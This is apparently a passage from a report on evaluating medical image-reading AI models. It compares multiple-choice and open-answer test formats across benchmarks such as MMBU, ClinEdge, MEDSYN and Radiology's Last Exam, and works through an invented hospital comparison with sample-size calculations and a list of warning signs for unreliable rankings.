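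The evidence here that skill transfers from closed to open questions is weaker than it looks. The training mix also contained VQA-RAD and SLAKE questions in both formats, so the model had practised on open questions from the datasets later used to test it. The mix included 3,548 listed VQA-RAD examples, but the whole dataset has only 3,515 questions. Duplicates could explain the difference, but so could test questions that leaked into the training data. A model can also raise its token F1 by learning the short answer style of these datasets, even if its medical accuracy stays the same.

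Still, the result shows that a model can learn from a large amount of closed data without losing its ability to answer in free text. The method differed from ReVeL's in ways that may matter. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues first trained the model to reproduce full explanations that go from the visible findings to the answer, so guessing the right letter was not rewarded at that stage. They told the model that edited these explanations not to rely mainly on eliminating options. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the trained model for drifting far from what it had learned, which Liu and colleagues did not do. Nobody has tested which of these differences protects open answers.

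### Reading a specialist's lead on a leaderboard

If a medical model beats the general model it came from on a multiple-choice leaderboard, a buyer can infer that medical training made it better at choosing between given answers on that kind of question. MMBU suggests that the buyer should not also infer that it gives better open-ended answers. With options, the medical model leads in 8 of the 18 comparisons, each time by more than the margin of error. Without options, it keeps a clear lead in only two of those eight, both involving OctoMed-7B. The general model is clearly ahead in three, and the other three are too close to call.

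Specialists' lead over general models may not carry over even to another multiple-choice test. The specialists that D'Cunha and colleagues examined all scored higher than their general counterparts on PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. On the matching parts of MMBU, OctoMed scored higher than its counterpart, MedGemma scored about the same and the Lingshu models scored lower. This may be because developers often train medical models on the first three datasets or on related material. Specialists also do not always have a lead to begin with. In *JMed48k*, the best medical model scored 45.0% on exam questions with images, while the general Qwen3.5-VL-27B scored 57.6%.

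A buyer considering a specialist model should therefore ask the vendor which general model it was built from, which benchmarks its training questions came from, and how both models score on the same questions without answer options. If the specialist's lead disappears without the options, the general model may be just as good for tasks that don't come with a list of answers. If both scores without options are close to zero, as many are in MMBU, they give no evidence that either model can do such tasks.

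## Choosing a format for a clinical comparison

A hospital choosing between systems should first consider how its staff will use them. Some clinical tasks come with a list of possible answers. A radiologist reading a mammogram assigns a category from BI-RADS, a fixed scale from 0 to 6, and a triage system reports whether a head CT shows bleeding. A multiple-choice test is realistic for those tasks, but not for a first read of an unexplained chest X-ray.

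| Clinical task | Suitable format | What the format costs |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a category on a fixed scale | Multiple choice, with the whole scale as options | Misses findings that the scale doesn't cover |
| Flag urgent scans | Yes/no | Tests only the condition in the question |
| Check a colleague's report | True/false for each statement | Doesn't test whether the model notices what the report left out |
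| First read of an unexplained image | Short free answer | Needs a judge, and cases with a clear answer |
| Suggest diagnoses for a difficult case | Ranked list with a maximum length | Doesn't show whether the model can settle on one |
| Write a report or reply to a patient | Full answer graded by clinicians | Takes a lot of expert time |

For a fixed scale, every question should offer every category. Offering only four of seven categories, for example, would make elimination easier than it is in the clinic. The size of an error also matters, since confusing neighbouring categories is usually less serious than calling a suspicious lesion benign.

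Accuracy is a poor measure for triage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head CTs show bleeding. A system that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but finds none of the bleeds. A system that finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 scans is only 90% accurate but far more useful. Results from a yes/no test should therefore include sensitivity (the share of bleeds found) and specificity (the share of other scans correctly cleared).

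### Harder options and longer answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, so many teams try to improve the format before abandoning it. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedThinkVQA, a benchmark built from radiology teaching cases. The wrong options in its test set are alternative diagnoses that each case's experts had considered. The team removed 137 cases whose history gave away the diagnosis. When a case had too many wrong options, they preferred those that the model o4-mini had chosen by mistake. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 57.2% on the 720 test cases, where guessing would score 20%.

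Plausible options can still contain clues. The MedQA-MM team trained a small model to guess from the options, and it scored 57.8%, matching Claude. The two scores may come from different selections of cases, and they don't show that Claude ignored the images.

Adding distractors lowers the chance level, but an option that nobody would choose adds little difficulty. Filtering out questions that models can answer from the text alone also helps, although MedQA-MM's filtering left text-only scores well below chance. Choosing distractors from one model's mistakes makes the test especially hard for that model, so a hospital should use the mistakes of a model it isn't comparing.

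Marking each option true or false allows for several correct answers, or none. But if one statement in five is true, a model that always answers "false" gets 80% of the statements right, so the results should give separate scores for true and false statements.

Full answers can reveal errors that an option letter can't, such as unsafe advice that a model adds to its reply. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) took 5,620 consultations from a Chinese internet hospital and cut each one off at a point where the doctor's reply depended partly on an image the patient had sent. Models then wrote the next reply. A language model scored each reply against physician-revised criteria for that case, weighted from −20 for harmful content to +20 for desirable content. Some leading models met at least as many positive criteria as the original doctors, but they also triggered more negative ones and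 scored lower overall.

Grading by a judge model also needs checking. In *MedGEN-Bench*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found only moderate agreement between their judge model and clinicians in an audit of 1,000 cases. Most of the benchmark's tasks require generated or edited images, so the judge may do better on text alone.

### When options do not help

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) provide the clearest medical example of answer options failing to help. They tested seven systems on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, which clinicians had chosen as likely to defeat pattern matching. Six scenarios appeared in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats with the same patient, imaging and clinical question, giving 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs, the system passed in one format and failed in the other.

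| Scenario | Passed, multiple choice | Passed, free response | Passed only multiple choice | Passed only free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn cervical spine | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed knee fixation | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Hip fracture with other illness | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Several leg injuries | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 | 1 |
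| Childhood deformity on both sides | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 of 42 | 12 of 42 | 6 | 10 |

The split of 10 to 6 in favour of free response could easily be chance (p = 0.45). Six of the 10 come from the cervical spine scenario, and without that scenario the split is 6 to 4 in favour of multiple choice. The 42 verdicts also come from only six scenarios, so they carry much less information than 42 separate patients would.

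Multiple choice was unusually demanding here. Several distractors were wrong answers that systems had given in free response, and a system that picked the right option still failed if it had misread the image or reasoned badly. In another case, outside these six scenarios, all seven systems chose the right option but three failed for misreading the image. Grading only the chosen option could therefore have favoured multiple choice more. Free-response grading could be too lenient, since according to the grading notes a system could pass by describing every reasonable course of action somewhere in its answer.

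The 38% of changed verdicts does not establish that the format effect is real, though Sharma and colleagues conclude that it does because the interval around it excludes zero. They report that the same system sometimes answered the same case differently on another date, and the benchmark counts one response per case, so some verdicts would probably have changed if they had asked the same question twice in the same format. ClinEdge is good evidence that free response can be easier on a particular hard case, but it is too small to estimate how often this happens.

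In a larger text-only comparison, Taveekitworachai and colleagues also found that 7 of 15 models, all of them open-weight, scored over 3 points higher on judged short answers than on multiple choice. The largest difference was for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 43.2% on short answers and 13.4% on multiple choice. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its multiple-choice score to 31.2%. Much of the difference therefore came from how the model responded to the prompt. The short-answer set also left out questions that didn't convert to short answers, which may have made it easier.

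### Listing a diagnosis and settling on one

A model may include the right disease in a list of possible diagnoses and still fail to choose it. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both listing and choosing, using published case reports that combine scans, laboratory results and other evidence. In the first task, a model wrote a ranked list of diagnoses, and a GPT-5 judge checked whether the list included the final diagnosis. In the second, the model chose the final diagnosis from a set of options. Two senior physicians also did both tasks. The results reported here are for the 398 English cases.

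| Reader | Right diagnosis in the list (%) | Right diagnosis selected (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior physicians | 77.1 | 72.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.6 | 60.5 | 28.1 |
| o3 | 86.2 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9 | 64.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6 | 62.8 | 17.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 60.7 | 38.7 | 22.0 |

The four strongest models did better than the physicians at listing the diagnosis but worse at selecting it. Across all 18 models, scores on the two tasks differed by about 21 points on average.

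A list gives the model several chances to name the disease, so this isn't a format gap. The wrong options were also chosen to be close to the right answer. They came from a list written by GPT-5, so they may have been especially likely to mislead GPT-5.2, which ranked first on lists and fourth on selection. GPT-5.2's relationship to the judge could have helped it on the lists, a bias that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

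Poor image reading explains part of the difficulty. When the team replaced the images with experts' written findings, selection accuracy rose by 11 to 19 points in the nine models they retested, and GPT-5.2 reached 75.1%. A hospital that wants ideas for a difficult case could reasonably use the list score, but that score would be badly misleading for a system that must commit to one diagnosis.

### Radiology's Last Exam

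*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tests short answers without giving any options. The first version contains 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases, each with a single diagnosis that a radiologist could make from the image. The prompt asked for the most specific diagnosis on one line, with no explanation. Graders gave 1 point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer.

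Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. Two months later, the same team reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through its API.

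The claim that Gemini outscored the trainees is uncertain because the original paper's trainee scores are inconsistent. It gives their overall score as 45%, but its breakdown by scan type gives 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which would average about 56%. The overall score and the breakdown can't both be right. The models' scores don't have this inconsistency.

The second version has 200 cases and also tests whether readers know when to abstain. Readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The team keeps adding new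 models, so the radiologists' lead may have changed.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists. Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on a third measure, how well a system hands uncertain cases to a person. An example shows how the scoring rule can change the order. Suppose a system answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 60% right. It earns 1,200 points and loses 800, leaving 400. Another system gets 50% right, gets 10% wrong and declines the rest, and it finishes with 800.

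For unsupervised first reads, the confidence-weighted score is more relevant than accuracy. If a radiologist will check every answer, accuracy may matter more. RadLE has no multiple-choice version, so it can't show whether providing answer options would change how the models rank.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems, A and B, to name the main abnormality on emergency chest X-rays at night, when no radiologist is on site. The doctors on duty won't have a list of possible answers, so the hospital decides in advance to choose by short-answer score. It also runs a multiple-choice version to see how misleading the vendors' published scores might be. All results below are invented.

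The hospital first needs to know how many X-rays to use. The answer depends on u, the share of cases that exactly one system gets right, and d, the difference it wants to detect:

n = (1.96√u + 0.84√(u − d²))² / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level.

| Cases that only one system gets right | X-rays needed for a 5-point difference | X-rays needed for a 10-point difference |
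|---|---|---|
| 20% | 626 | 155 |
| 30% | 940 | 234 |
| 40% | 1,254 | 312 |

A pilot of about 100 cases gives a rough value of u, the share of cases on which two systems disagree. In ClinEdge, the best and worst systems disagreed on 11 of 32 cases, or 34%. With u at 30%, a test of 50 cases, the size of the first RadLE, can reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more. Showing that A's lead over B changes by 5 points between formats could take nearly 1,900 cases, because the lead in each format is uncertain.

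The hospital's pilot gives 30%, so it aims for 1,000 abnormal X-rays. It takes them from its own archive in date order to avoid hand-picking, and uses only one per patient to avoid related questions. Two radiologists independently write a diagnosis from each X-ray and its referral note. A case stays in if they agree or can settle on a short list of acceptable answers. They do all of this before seeing any output from A or B. The hospital also adds 300 normal X-rays to measure false alarms, since a system that reports disease on every X-ray could do well if tested only on abnormal ones.

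For the multiple-choice version, the radiologists add four wrong diagnoses they would seriously consider, and a program shuffles the options. Each system then answers every case in both formats, with and without the X-ray, each time in a new conversation. The hospital tests the product version and settings its staff would use.

A judge model from a third company marks the short answers and scores A at 50.0% and B at 56.0%. For each system, the two radiologists then check 200 answers the judge accepted and 100 it rejected, without knowing which system produced them or how the judge marked them.

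| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were right | 95% | 92% |
| Rejected answers that were right | 4% | 3% |
| Score after correction | 49.5% | 52.8% |

The judge was more lenient with B, and correcting for this reduces B's lead from 6 points to 3.3. The margin of error is now about 5 points either way because the check used a limited sample. The hospital could enlarge that sample, but with only two systems it is simpler for both radiologists to mark all 2,000 short answers and resolve their disagreements together. At 15 seconds per answer, the marking takes each radiologist a little over eight hours.

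The hospital would publish this table:

| Test | System A (%) | System B (%) | A minus B, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, marked by radiologists | 49.5 | 54.2 | −4.7 (−8.1 to −1.3) |
| Multiple choice, five options | 75.0 | 71.0 | +4.0 (+0.8 to +7.2) |
| Format gap | 25.5 | 16.8 | +8.7 (+4.1 to +13.3) |
| Short answer, no image | 14.0 | 13.0 | +1.0 (−0.9 to +2.9) |
| Multiple choice, no image | 46.0 | 38.0 | +8.0 (+4.6 to +11.4) |
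| False alarms on normal X-rays | 8.0 | 11.0 | −3.0 (−7.1 to +1.1) |

The interval for the format gap is calculated as if the two leads were independent, so it is probably a little too wide. The hospital should list the product versions, the dates, the rules for choosing cases, and how often each system declined to answer or gave an unreadable reply below the table. It should also give the score a system would get by always naming the most common diagnosis.

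System A scores higher than System B on multiple-choice questions but lower on open-ended ones. A's 4-point multiple-choice lead is weak evidence that it reads images better, because it leads by 8 points when neither system is given the X-ray. B is the better choice for this use unless it raises too many false alarms. The 300 normal X-rays are too few to tell, and most emergency X-rays may be normal, so the hospital should test more normal X-rays before buying a system.

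### Signs that a published ranking is unreliable

Most published comparisons lack some of these checks. These signs should make a reader doubt the order of the models:

- *The leaders are bunched near the maximum.* García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, ran 12 model configurations on Spain's 2026 specialty-entry exams. The best scored 94.8%. All 12 answered 668 of 828 questions correctly, which left only 160 that could separate them.
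- *One average covers questions with and without images.* On the same exams, the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high on image questions as on the others, even when the models received the images. A high overall score can hide this.
- *There is no simple baseline or no-image score.* Always choosing the longest option scored 34.6% on those exams.
- *The lead is too small for the number of questions.* ClinEdge's best system passed 8 of 32 cases and its worst passed 5, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.55). Sharma and colleagues rightly decline to rank them.
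- *Each model ran only once.* Gemini 3.0 Pro's three runs on the first RadLE scored 26, 29.5 and 30 out of 50, according to Datta and colleagues. A rival 3 points behind on a single run might come out ahead on the next.
- *A model related to one of the contestants wrote the distractors or judged the answers.* This can help or harm that contestant, as MEDSYN's use of GPT-5 for both jobs illustrates.
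- *Unreadable replies count as wrong, but nobody reports how many there were.*
- *The multiple-choice and open-ended scores come from different questions.*
- *The ranking uses a measure that doesn't match the intended use.* A model that leads on accuracy may be a poor choice for work where a confident mistake does more harm than an unanswered question.
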